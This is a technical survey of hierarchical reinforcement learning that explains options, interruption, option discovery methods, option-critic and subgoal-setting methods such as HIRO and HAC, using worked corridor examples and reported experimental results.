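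In *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Precup and Singh tested intra-option learning in the four rooms with an agent that chose only primitive actions, at random. The agent learned accurate values for all eight hallway options without ever selecting one, which is impossible for methods that learn from whole options. When the agent could also select options, intra-option learning still reached accurate values considerably faster than two methods that wait for each option to end. One of those methods also updated the values of the primitive actions taken along the way, so the advantage did not come merely from using more of the steps.

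The same idea speeds up learning an option's reward and transition models, and it can also train the option's internal policy. In the 1999 paper, the researchers supplied the subgoals themselves, giving each hallway option a value of 1 for ending in its target hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. Ordinary Q-learning then learned all eight policies from the same random moves.

One drawback of intra-option learning is that each update moves value by only one step. Suppose that cell 4 already has its correct value, all the values for "run to 4" are 0, and the step size is 1. One run from cell 0 corrects the option's value in cell 0 if the program waits for the option to end before updating, but intra-option updates made during the same run correct only the value in cell 3. The method also requires Markov options, and its convergence proof assumes that their internal policies are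 deterministic and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

### Abstract machines and MAXQ

Two other formalisms from the late 1990s give the designer different ways to build in knowledge. In Parr and Russell's (1998) hierarchies of abstract machines, the designer writes a partial program made of small machines. Each machine can take an action, call another machine, return to the machine that called it, or stop at a choice point. The agent learns only what to do at the choice points. For example, a corridor machine might always move right as far as cell 4 and leave the next direction for the agent to learn. The time between choice points varies, so they also form an SMDP. Sutton and colleagues credit Parr with a detailed proof of a result very similar to theirs.

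Options and machines differ mainly in how they use the designer's knowledge. Options can be added to the primitive actions, which leaves the agent able to express every policy, while a machine restricts the policies available to it. This restriction can shorten learning a great deal, but the agent cannot find a good route if the machine's program excludes it.

Dietterich's MAXQ, also from 1998, divides a task into a tree of subtasks. Each subtask has its own end states and can have its own reward for reaching them, and the agent learns a policy for each. MAXQ also splits the value of choosing a subtask into the expected reward during the subtask and the expected reward afterwards. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the value of choosing "run to 4" from cell 1 on the way to cell 8 is −3 for the subtask plus −4 for the rest of the trip. Another task that uses "run to 4" can reuse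 the −3 and has to learn only the value of what follows.

This reuse can make the overall policy worse. MAXQ searches for a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The best overall policy that the hierarchy allows is called hierarchically optimal, and it may require a subtask to do something that looks wasteful when judged only by that subtask's own goal.

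Suppose the agent is in cell 2 and must reach cell 8, and its first subtask is to leave cells 1 to 5. The subtask ends in cell 0 or cell 6. Cell 0 is closer, so the recursively optimal policy goes left, and the whole trip takes 2 + 8 = 10 moves. Going right takes four moves to finish the subtask, but the whole trip takes only 4 + 2 = 6. The designer could fix this by giving each exit its value for the larger task, 0.430 for cell 0 and 0.81 for cell 6. The agent would then go right, but the subtask's policy would depend on the goal being cell 8, and the agent would have to relearn it for a goal on the left.

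### Interrupting an option

So far, the agent has always run its options to the end, which can waste moves when something unexpected happens. Suppose that "run to 4" also works from the right-hand side, and that the floor of cell 2 is slippery. An agent running to cell 4 from cell 0 slides from cell 2 to cell 6. If it finishes the option, it walks back to cell 4 and then goes to cell 8, which takes six moves. If it switches to "run to 8" at once, it needs only two.

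The values that the agent already has are enough to detect this. Continuing with "run to 4" from cell 6 is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531, and a fresh choice is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Sutton and colleagues proposed interrupting option o whenever

Q(s,o) < V(s)

where V(s) is the value of letting the high-level policy choose again. Their interruption theorem states that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the original from every state. It is strictly better from any state where the agent has some chance of interrupting. To see why, imagine an agent that interrupts once and stays committed afterwards. It has exchanged a lower value for a higher one, so it has lost nothing, and the same argument applies to the next interruption and all later ones.

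They demonstrated the gain from interruption with a navigation task on a plane. Each of seven options led the agent straight to one landmark from anywhere within a circle around it. When the agent had to finish each option, its best route ran from landmark to landmark and took 600 steps. With interruption, it cut the corners and took 474 steps, without further learning. The best possible route took 425. In another task, the agent had to push a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, but its options could only bring the mass to a stop at 1 or at 2. Without interruption, the agent slowed almost to a standstill at 1 and needed over 200 steps, compared with 121 when it could interrupt.

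An agent can even reconsider at every step, so that no option runs for more than one step. The options are still useful, because they let the program find the values in fewer sweeps. But the theorem assumes that the values are correct. If they are estimates, an error can make the agent abandon a good option, perhaps repeatedly.

The termination condition is part of the option and determines what the internal policy learns to do. Interruption leaves the option unchanged and only lets the high-level policy choose again before the option would have terminated.

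### When the agent reconsiders, and what it was trained for

If an agent learns its values while fully committing to each multi-step action and then starts interrupting those actions, it is acting in a way it was not trained for. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish execution loss, which comes from staying committed when the agent acts, from policy loss, which comes from having trained the high-level policy for an agent that stays committed.

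Their example is a grid with a large obstacle in the middle, so the agent has to go round by the left or the right. Each step costs 1. The high-level policy chooses between two subgoals, each exactly five moves away, and the low-level policy takes the shortest path to the chosen one. Without any luck, the left route takes 12 steps and the right route 14. But each route passes a corner where the agent has a 50% chance of being carried forward, by two cells on the left and by eight on the right. The average returns are:

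| High-level policy | Agent stays committed | Agent reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for commitment | −12 | −11 |
| Trained for reconsidering | −14 | −8 |

The policy trained for commitment goes left, where the agent may be carried forward and overshoot its subgoal by one cell. A committed agent then walks back to the subgoal and loses the ground it gained, so it takes 12 steps whether or not it is carried forward. An agent that reconsiders keeps going and takes 10 steps when it is carried forward, so it averages 11.

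The policy trained for reconsidering goes right. If the corner doesn't carry the agent forward, the agent steps away and back to try again, which takes two moves. It needs one such retry on average, so the trip takes 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps on average. If the same policy has to stay committed to its subgoal, the agent walks back to that subgoal even after being carried almost the whole way up, and the trip always takes 14 steps.

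Interruption alone therefore recovers one of the four steps lost. Recovering the other three requires different training, because an agent whose training assumes it will stay committed to each multi-step action does not learn to prefer the right-hand route. Liu and Jing argue that the 1999 work identified only the execution loss.

They also prove that reconsidering at every step is never worse than the original way of acting if the high-level policy was optimal for that way of acting and either the hierarchy has only two levels or the top level can directly choose everything a lower task can. With two levels, the top policy can always choose the current option again, so it loses nothing by reconsidering.

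With three levels, choosing again from the top can lower the value of the top task, as Liu and Jing show with a counterexample. This can happen because the tasks in between have their own rewards. Suppose a delivery robot's top policy is rewarded for speed and has chosen "go to the third floor", a task that is rewarded for saving energy. The lift on the ground floor was out of order, so the task's policy chose the stairs. Halfway up, the robot passes a working lift. Finishing the stairs would take another 20 seconds, and the lift would take 60. If the robot chooses again from the top, the top policy selects "go to the third floor" again, and that task's policy now selects the lift. The stairs would earn more reward for the top task, but the top policy cannot choose them directly.

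Reconsidering at every step is also a poor way to train from scratch. The agent loses the sustained behaviour that helps it explore, and interrupted options rarely get to learn from a complete attempt. Liu and Jing therefore collect experience with a committed agent but train the high-level values as if the agent reconsidered after every step:

Q(s,o) ← r + γ max over o′ of Q(s′,o′)

They tested this in versions of the four rooms with random disturbances, using option-critic, a method that learns its own options from reward. In one version, a third of all unobstructed moves took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. In the other, a third took it to a random cell anywhere in the grid, and the remaining moves could still slip. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal:

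| Disturbance | Options | Committed | Reconsiders | Reconsiders and trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Slips and long jumps | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Slips and long jumps | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Both changes reduced the average in all 12 settings that Liu and Jing tried, but in some settings the results varied widely between training runs. With four options and slips, the standard deviation was 35 steps for the agent that only reconsidered and 2 for the agent trained to reconsider. The agents also had limited training, so the figures do not measure the gaps in the theorem, which concern optimal policies.

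Outside the four-rooms environment, the gains were mostly small. In HAC, where one policy sets subgoals for another, reconsidering raised success from 49% to 72% in a navigation task with random disturbances, but by only two or three percentage points in three other tasks. With a simulated running robot, the agent reconsidered at every step during the last quarter of training. Its average return rose by 0.5% with two options and 7% with eight, but both gains were much smaller than the spread between runs.

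The new training rule also brings back the long chains of estimates that options were supposed to shorten. Because it bootstraps after every primitive action, the value of cell 0 in the corridor would again depend on a chain of eight estimates instead of two. Liu and Jing acknowledge that errors can build up over long horizons as a result.

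## Finding useful multi-step actions automatically

So far, a person has supplied every option, including the corridor's "run to 4" and "run to 8". An agent that has to find its own options has to search a huge number of possibilities. Even in the corridor, there are 2⁹ × 2⁹ = 262,144 possible options if each one fixes a move for every cell and a set of cells to stop in.

Klissarov and colleagues judge options mainly by how much they help with exploration, credit assignment (working out which earlier decisions led to a result) and transfer to new situations. An option rarely helps with all three equally. Running to an end wall helps the corridor agent explore, but it doesn't help an agent that has to stop in cell 4. They also warn that finding good options can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent, so the search is worthwhile only if the agent then uses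 the options enough.

An agent can't measure these benefits before it has the options, so discovery methods optimise something easier to compute. Some methods leave part of the choice to a person. In *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues (2025) divide the states into connected regions by hand, and their agent learns options that take it from one region to another. The methods below also try to find the options' targets automatically.

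### Doorways and other bottlenecks

The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* list several early proposals for useful subgoals, including states that the agent visits only on successful attempts and states that lie between densely connected regions. Researchers call the latter bottlenecks, and the standard example is a doorway.

If two rooms of 25 cells each are joined by a single doorway cell, an agent that starts beside the doorway and moves at random in four directions needs 100 moves on average to step into it. An option for reaching the doorway would get the agent there in one move and make the other room easy to explore.

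Most bottleneck methods treat states as the nodes of a graph and draw a link wherever one move leads from one state to another. The program builds this graph from recorded transitions, looks for bottlenecks, and trains one option for each, with a reward for arriving. Klissarov and colleagues describe three ways to find them:

- Diverse density, which McGovern and Barto used in 2001, is high for states that appear on successful attempts and not on failed ones. The agent has to solve the task several times first, so this cannot help it reach the goal for the first time.
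- Q-Cut, from 2002, divides the graph into a part containing the start and a part containing the goal, so that as little transition probability as possible crosses the division. In the two rooms, the best cut is at the doorway.
- Betweenness, which Şimşek and Barto recommended in 2008, measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. The doorway lies on every path between the rooms, which accounts for 625 of the 1,225 pairs of other cells.

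Q-Cut and betweenness give different results in the corridor. Q-Cut's criterion gives every cut between neighbouring cells the same value, so it doesn't single one out. Betweenness is highest at cell 4, which lies between 16 pairs of cells, while cells 1 and 7 each lie between 7 pairs. Betweenness therefore selects cell 4 as the target, as the designer did.

Options that end in doorways can greatly speed up planning once the agent has them, as the hallway options in the four rooms showed. But finding bottlenecks in this way requires an explicit graph, which is impractical for large or continuous state spaces. A doorway may also lead nowhere useful, in which case the agent reaches it reliably without getting any closer to reward. Klissarov and colleagues note that, with a few exceptions, the link between bottlenecks and higher reward is not well understood.

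A bottleneck can be a condition, such as holding a key, rather than a place. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to pick up a key to open a door. If an option's target is the whole screen image with the key in hand, the agent can get the key but miss the target because an enemy is in a different position than in that image. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) learns which parts of the image matter for each subgoal and ignores the rest. In this game and two smaller environments, the method outperformed flat agents and a hierarchical agent that discovered subgoals in the same way but compared whole images.

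Subgoals can also depend on one another. In an example from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025), a craftsman needs wood and stone to build a pickaxe. Once the agent can obtain stone reliably, it does so on purpose and observes which other subgoals become reachable. From these trials, the program builds a graph of prerequisites and prioritizes subgoals with a large estimated effect on the final goal. The paper reports that this method needs less training than earlier ones, both on artificial graphs and in Minecraft. However, the designer has to list the resources that can serve as subgoals, and the theory assumes that the agent never loses a resource after obtaining it.

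An option is of little use if it ends where no other option can start. Skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, prevents this by working backwards from the goal. The agent learns an option for reaching the goal and a classifier for the states from which that option usually succeeds. Those states become the target of the next option, and the process continues until the chain reaches the start state. If the corridor agent could reliably reach cell 8 from cells 5 to 7, its next option would aim for any of those three cells. The agent needs demonstrations or some other way of reaching the goal before it can begin.

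### Directions in which the state changes slowly

Spectral methods use the same kind of graph but don't look for individual states. They look for functions u that change as little as possible between neighbouring states. The graph Laplacian, a matrix L, measures this change. It equals D − A, where A has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and D lists each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. For any function u,

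uᵀLu = sum over neighbouring pairs of (u(i) − u(j))²

A constant function has a total of 0 but gives the agent no direction. The next eigenvectors of L, which are functions that L only rescales, are the smoothest ones that remain. In the corridor, the smoothest is cos(π(i + ½)/9), where i is the cell number, and the next is cos(2π(i + ½)/9):

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
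| Smoothest | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.98 |
| Next | 0.94 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.77 | −1 | −0.77 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling turned such functions into options in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Each function u gives two "eigenoptions", one with a reward of u(s′) − u(s) for each move from s to s′ and one with the negative of that reward. An option ends when no action can lead to more reward. In the corridor, the smoothest function gives one option that runs to cell 0 and one that runs to cell 8. The next function gives one that runs to the nearer end and one that runs to cell 4.

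Suppose the agent chooses at random, with equal chances, among the moves and options that can take it somewhere from its current cell, plus moves into the wall. It has to finish every option it starts. The table gives the average number of moves it needs from cell 0 to stop at the goal:

| Choices | Goal at cell 8 | Goal at cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 72 | 20 |
| Moves and the first pair of options | 10 | 760 |
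| Moves and both pairs | 12 | 14 |

With only the first pair, the agent keeps running past cell 4. A similar pattern appeared in the 2017 experiments on grids, where an agent learned from random choices among moves and options. Over 100 trials, eigenoptions improved final performance in most scenarios, and the exceptions occurred when the agent had only a few of them.

Later methods train neural networks to approximate these functions from recorded transitions, without building the graph. They still need transitions from most of the environment, which a random agent can't provide. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) addresses this by having the agent repeatedly explore, learn the functions from what it has seen, train options on them, and use the options to explore further.

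Slow change is an imperfect guide because some things change slowly whatever the agent does. A countdown timer, for example, gives a smooth function, and an option rewarded for following it would collect reward without doing anything. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, counter this with a second training task, in which the network predicts the agent's action from two observations several steps apart. This favours features that the agent can influence.

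Their agent, Wayfarer, learns the functions, the options and the values of both options and primitive actions at the same time. They tested it on ten Atari games known for hard exploration or long delays before reward. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score after 200 million frames was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. It outperformed two established methods that also learn from a single stream of play, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and collects data from several copies at once.

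In shorter runs of 100 million frames, learning options multiplied the median score by 2.51 but the mean by only 1.21, so the benefit varied a lot between games. These comparisons used three runs per game. Wayfarer also did worse overall when it used its options only for exploration and learned no values for them, although this version was competitive in the hardest games to explore.

Within the first 6% of training in the detective game Private Eye, a single option learned to carry the investigator to a gun, an important item in the case. Reaching the gun with primitive actions takes about 600 correctly ordered decisions. In Pitfall!, other options learned to cross a deadly puddle and climb out of holes, but Wayfarer never scored above zero. Options that cover a lot of ground can still earn no reward, which is how methods that ignore the task's reward usually fail.

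Wayfarer's options also keep changing as its functions change, so an option may later lose a useful behaviour. The agent deals with this by learning the values of primitive actions from the moves its options make. In the run that Lintunen and Machado examined, it preferred options shortly after entering a new room and relied more on primitive actions as the room became familiar.

### Behaviours that a classifier can tell apart

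Diversity-based methods give the agent a set of labels and train it to behave recognisably differently under each one. The best known is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a label z at random and keeps it fixed for a set number of steps.
2. The agent follows a policy π(a|s,z), which takes the label as an input.
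3. A classifier q(z|s) learns to guess the label from each state the agent visits.
4. The policy learns from the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label.

The reward is high when the state gives the label away. DIAYN's full objective is

I(s;z) + H(a|s) − I(a;z|s)

I(s;z) is the mutual information between state and label, which measures how much seeing one reveals about the other. H(a|s) is the entropy of the actions, a measure of how varied they are. The last term discourages skills that differ only in their actions and not in the states they reach. Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies turns the objective into

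H(z) − H(z|s) + H(a|s,z)

Since the label probabilities are fixed, H(z) is constant. The agent has to make H(z|s) small, so that the label is easy to predict from the state, while keeping each skill's actions varied. The true p(z|s) is unknown, so the classifier approximates it. Any such approximation gives a lower bound on the objective, and the bound tightens as the classifier improves.

Suppose the corridor agent has two labels and starts in cell 4. Under one label it steps back and forth between cells 2 and 3, and under the other between cells 5 and 6. Once the agent leaves cell 4, the classifier can always identify the label, so both skills earn the maximum reward of log 1 − log ½ = 0.69 per step. Running to opposite ends of the corridor would earn no more per step. Similarly, a robot could make its labels identifiable by holding a slightly different pose for each one.

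The reward can discourage exploration. When a skill first reaches a cell, the classifier has no data from it and may give each label a probability of ½. The reward is then 0, compared with 0.69 in the familiar cells. Klissarov and colleagues describe DISDAIN, a later method that adds a novelty bonus to counteract this.

METRA, which Seohong Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the mutual information with a measure that takes distance into account. It learns a map φ from states to vectors, and uses a direction z in the vector space as the label. For each move, the skill earns

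(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, with the constraint ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for every possible move

Because no move can shift φ by more than 1, two states can be far apart under φ only if getting from one to the other takes many steps. In the corridor, φ can be the cell number, with z = 1 for right and z = −1 for left. Running from cell 4 to cell 8 earns 4. Going to cell 6 earns 2, and then stepping back and forth between cells 5 and 6 adds nothing, since each gain cancels the loss before it. Switching between slightly different poses earns little for the same reason.

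An earlier method, LSD, limited φ by the distance between the states' raw descriptions. METRA's step count also works for camera images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how hard it is to get from one view to the other. Park and colleagues tested METRA in five environments for walking and handling objects. They reported that it was the first method to learn varied ways of moving a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images without a task reward.

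METRA's reward is similar to the one for eigenoptions, because both methods reward changes in a learned function, and in the corridor they lead to the same pair of runs. They also share the weakness of rewarding long journeys whether or not there is anything useful at the end.

Skills may also be hard to combine if their effects are unpredictable. DADS, from 2020, rewards skills for leading to different states while keeping each skill's next states predictable. In one published example, six of its skills move a simulated four-legged robot along different paths. DADS also learns a model of what each skill does, so a planner can choose a sequence of skills for a new task.

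None of these labels specifies where a skill can sensibly start or when it should stop. Most methods let every skill start anywhere and run for a fixed time. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) first finds skills by dividing up recordings. It then trains a policy for each skill by imitation, and classifiers to predict where the skill can start and stop. A high-level policy can then choose among the skills as options.

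### Options trained on the task's own reward

The option-critic method drops these separate rewards and trains every part of an option to increase the return. Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced it in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). The designer chooses only the number of options and usually lets them start in any state.

The option's policy changes in much the same way as a flat agent's would. If an action leads to a high return while option o is running, the update makes it more likely:

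change in θ ∝ ∂log π(a|s,o)/∂θ × Q_U(s,o,a)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and Q_U(s,o,a) is the value of taking primitive action a in state s with option o running.

The update for terminations starts from U(s′,o), the arrival value from intra-option learning. It gives weight 1 − β to Q(s′,o), the value of continuing, and weight β to V(s′), the value of letting the high-level policy choose again. A small increase in β therefore changes U at the rate V(s′) − Q(s′,o). Writing the advantage of continuing as A(s′,o) = Q(s′,o) − V(s′), and the termination parameters as ψ, the update is

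change in ψ ∝ −∂β(s′,o)/∂ψ × A(s′,o)

The full gradients average these terms over the states and options that the agent encounters. The option becomes longer where continuing is better than choosing again, and shorter where continuing is worse. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) points out that this matches the interruption rule, except that the agent learns when to stop instead of comparing values each time.

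Options often lose their purpose during training. In one common failure, every option ends after a single step. If V(s′) is the value of the best option, the advantage of continuing the current option is never positive, so the update can raise the termination probability but never lower it. Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 4, with estimated values of 0.650 for its current option and 0.656 for another. The advantage is −0.006, so the update makes the current option more likely to end, even if the difference is only estimation error.

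In the other collapse, one option does everything and the rest go unused. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained to maximize return tend to disappear because the agent doesn't need them to act optimally. A single option that runs forever is a flat policy, and options that last one step don't extend decisions over time either. The return alone doesn't penalize either outcome.

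The deliberation cost, which Harb and colleagues proposed in *When Waiting is not an Option*, penalises the agent by η for switching options. In the termination update, A(s′,o) becomes A(s′,o) + η, so another option has to be better by more than η before the update favours ending the current one. With η = 0.01, the corridor agent's advantage of −0.006 becomes +0.004, and its option grows longer. The penalty doesn't prevent one option from doing everything, and may even encourage this if η is too high, because the agent can avoid the penalty by never switching. The designer also has to find a suitable η for each environment.

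Option-critic's best-known result was that agents with more options reached the goal faster in the four rooms. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested whether longer actions were responsible. They compared agents that learned when to end their options with agents that had to end them after every step. Over 350 training runs, with a cost of 1 per move and a limit of 1,000 moves, the average numbers of steps to the goal were:

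| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned terminations | 963 | 821 | 377 | 117 |
| Every option ends after one step | 963 | 822 | 384 | 122 |
| Every option ends after one step, with random actions in training | 37 | 45 | 55 | 85 |

Adding options helped just as much when none of them lasted longer than one step. The last row shows why. In the original settings, an option's policy hardly explored, and each update was so large that an advantage of 0.008 was enough to raise an action's probability from 25% to over 70%. So an option settled on the first action that looked good in a state and stopped learning there. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. When 10% of the actions in training were random, a single option solved the task, and adding more made the results worse.

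Extra options served as backups for options that chose wrong actions. In the version where half of all moves sent the agent to a random cell, a typical option settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states, regardless of the number of options. With eight options, all of them were wrong in only 4% of states, so the high-level policy usually had a good one to choose. It still chose a wrong one in 43% of states when a good one was available.

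Under the original reward, which was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, learned terminations reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. Liu and Jing argue that the termination rule can stop the high-level policy from trying other options, which does more harm when there are more of them.

These results concern one algorithm, mostly in one small grid, though two versions with neural networks and continuous positions showed the same benefit from exploration. They do not contradict Wayfarer's gains, because Wayfarer's options get their rewards from the structure of the environment and end with a fixed probability at each step. Liu and Jing leave open whether a deliberation cost would make learned terminations reliably useful, since their proofs apply only to terminations trained on the return alone.

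## Training one policy to set subgoals for another

Nachum, Lee and colleagues, whose own method appears below, could not get option-critic to work on a simulated four-legged robot. They thought the main reason was that the options had only the task's reward from which to learn to walk. A subgoal adds another reward, based on how close the agent comes to reaching it.

In the usual design, a high-level policy picks a subgoal and a goal-conditioned low-level policy tries to reach it:

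1. The high-level policy observes the state and picks a subgoal w.
2. For the next k steps, the low-level policy chooses primitive actions from the current state and w. It gets a reward for approaching or reaching w.
3. The program adds up the task's own rewards over those k steps and credits the total to the high-level policy. It stores one high-level transition, made of the starting state, the subgoal, the total reward and the state k steps later.
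4. The high-level policy picks the next subgoal.

Each subgoal therefore acts as an option that can start anywhere and ends after at most k steps. In the corridor, with k = 4 and the goal at cell 8, a trained high-level policy would set cell 4 and then cell 8 as subgoals.

The design goes back to Dayan and Hinton's feudal learning of 1993, which had two rules. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out the manager's command, whether or not the command helped with the manager's own task. A low-level policy that reaches cell 4 on command gets its full reward even if the task's goal was cell 0. Under information hiding, a sub-manager does not see the task its manager was given, and a manager does not see how its sub-managers carry out its commands.

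These rules let the low-level policy learn something useful even from a bad subgoal, and what it learns stays useful when the task changes. But a low-level policy that sees only its subgoal cannot correct a bad one, so several later methods relax one of the two rules.

### Old records of a changing low level

Suppose both policies start untrained. From cell 0, the high-level policy sets cell 4 as the subgoal. The low-level policy moves right, right, left and right, and stops at cell 2. The program stores "in cell 0, chose cell 4, arrived in cell 2".

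A thousand episodes later, the low-level policy reliably reaches cell 4 in four moves, but the old record is still in the replay buffer. An update from that record moves the value of commanding cell 4 towards 0.9⁴ × V(2,8) = 0.349, as if commanding cell 4 were no better than commanding cell 2. The correct value is now 0.9⁴ × V(4,8) = 0.430.

For the high-level policy, the low-level policy is part of the environment, and training keeps changing it. The same subgoal leads to different states at different times, so the transition probabilities that Q-learning relies on keep changing. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Random exploration by the low-level policy makes it worse. The program could discard old data and learn only from the current policies, but then it would need much more experience.

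### HIRO

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents HIRO, a method that keeps the old data but changes the recorded subgoal. It looks for a subgoal that would make the current low-level policy take the recorded actions.

HIRO states subgoals as changes in the state. From cell 0, cell 4 is "+4", and after one move to the right the program updates this to "+3", so the target itself stays put. The low-level reward is minus the remaining distance:

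r = −‖s + w − s′‖

To correct an old record, the program compares ten candidate subgoals. One is the original, another is the change that the agent actually achieved, and the other eight are random variations on the achieved change. It keeps the candidate w̃ under which the recorded actions are most likely. With continuous actions and random exploration noise, this means making

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, w̃ᵢ)‖²

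as large as possible, where μ is the current low-level policy and the sum runs over the k recorded steps.

Suppose the current low-level policy in the corridor moves towards its subgoal 90% of the time and, once there, moves in either direction with equal probability. If the subgoal is cell 4, the recorded moves have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07, because the third move goes the wrong way. If the subgoal is cell 2, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36. The program therefore changes the record to "chose cell 2, arrived in cell 2".

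The result depends on the current low-level policy. If that policy still turned back at cell 2 when commanded to reach cell 4, and made each of the four recorded moves with probability 0.9, the original subgoal would score 0.66. HIRO would then leave the record unchanged, since it would still be accurate.

Nachum and colleagues also tried weighting each old record by how much more or less likely its actions had become. This is unbiased in theory, but each weight was a product of k probability ratios and varied too much to be useful.

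They tested HIRO on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the average result of the best policy within 10 million steps. Gathering is scored in apples minus bombs, and the other tasks as the share of attempts that ended within 5 units of the target, in passages 8 units wide:

| Task | HIRO | FeUdal Networks design | Pre-trained skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather apples and avoid bombs | 3.02 | 0.01 | 1.92 |
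| Walk round a U-shaped corridor | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Push a block out of the way | 92% | 0% | 2% |
| Push a block into a chasm and cross it | 66% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows a method that first learns varied ways of moving and then trains a policy to choose among them. The FeUdal Networks column shows an imitation built inside HIRO's code, because the original code was not public.

Without its correction, HIRO still did quite well, but it fell clearly behind the full method on the two tasks with blocks. Training the low-level policy first and then freezing it also removes the non-stationarity. This worked better than the full method on gathering, which needs the same kind of walking throughout, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot has to learn new movements as it reaches new places. Nachum and colleagues took the gathering result as evidence that their correction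 is imperfect.

### HAC

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler correction in its method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). In its records, the program replaces the chosen subgoal with whatever state the low level reached. After the failed trip to cell 4, it stores "chose cell 2, arrived in cell 2", regardless of how the current low-level policy would behave. The high-level policy therefore learns as if the low-level policy could already reach every subgoal it has reached once. These records stay valid as the low level improves.

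HIRO and HAC produce the same record here, but their records differ if the low-level policy still turns back at cell 2 when commanded to reach cell 4. HAC's record omits the failure, while HIRO's keeps the command for cell 4, so the high-level policy learns what that command currently achieves.

HAC also applies hindsight experience replay (HER) at every level. A level gets a reward of −1 for every choice that doesn't reach the goal and 0 for one that does.

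This creates a gap in what the high-level policy learns. If each subgoal gets at most four moves, the records will include many cases of the agent choosing cell 8 from cells 4 to 7 and arriving, which is worth 0, but none of it choosing cell 8 from cell 0. A network may extend that value to cell 0, and the high-level policy will then set a subgoal that the agent can't reach in four moves.

Levy and colleagues address this problem with subgoal tests. In a randomly chosen fraction of cases, the low level acts without exploration noise. If it fails to reach the subgoal within its limit of H actions, the program stores the originally chosen subgoal with a penalty of −H and no future reward. In the corridor, commanding cell 8 from cell 0 would have a value of −4, while commanding cell 4 and then cell 8 has a value of −1 + 0 = −1.

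A test can also fail because the low-level policy is still untrained. If cell 4 is within reach but the agent stops at cell 2, the test penalises a good subgoal. The penalty lowers the subgoal's value without ruling it out, because the program makes far more hindsight records than tests. Leaving out the tests made results significantly worse, and so did penalising every miss, including those caused by exploration noise.

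The tests also help when outcomes depend on luck. In the corridor with the risky jump, a lucky landing in cell 8 would enter the buffer as a successful choice of cell 8. Only the tests would add records of jumps that missed it.

Levy and colleagues tested HAC on grids, a pendulum, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. In every task, three-level agents did better than two-level agents, and both did better than flat agents with HER. They describe HAC as the first method to train three levels in parallel with continuous states and actions. The benefit of a third level may depend on this parallel training, since a method that trains one level at a time must finish each level before starting the next.

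HAC also outperformed HIRO on the three tasks used to compare them. But rewards were sparse and HIRO had no hindsight replay at either level, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how each method corrects old subgoals. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the relabelling rules themselves, using a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. HIRO's rule worked better than HAC's, and both sped up learning compared with no relabelling.

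### Recording failures as failures

In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue against using hindsight relabeling to train the high-level policy. If every place where the agent gets stuck counts as a successful choice of subgoal, they say, the policy keeps choosing subgoals that achieve little. Even when the agent eventually reaches the goal, the credit is spread over so many decisions that the early ones receive hardly any.

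In their method, SSE, the program builds a graph of landmarks and plans a route through them to each subgoal. The low-level policy follows the route from one waypoint to the next. An attempt produces one or two high-level records:

- If the agent reaches the subgoal, the program stores the choice with all the reward collected on the way.
- If it fails, the program stores the choice with a return of 0 and treats the episode as over.
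- If it failed but reached at least one waypoint, the program also stores the last waypoint as if it had been the subgoal, with the reward collected up to that point.

For the trip that stopped at cell 2, SSE would store "chose cell 4, return 0, end of episode" and "chose cell 2, arrived in cell 2". The second record is the same as HAC's. SSE records every failure, while HAC records only those that occur during testing.

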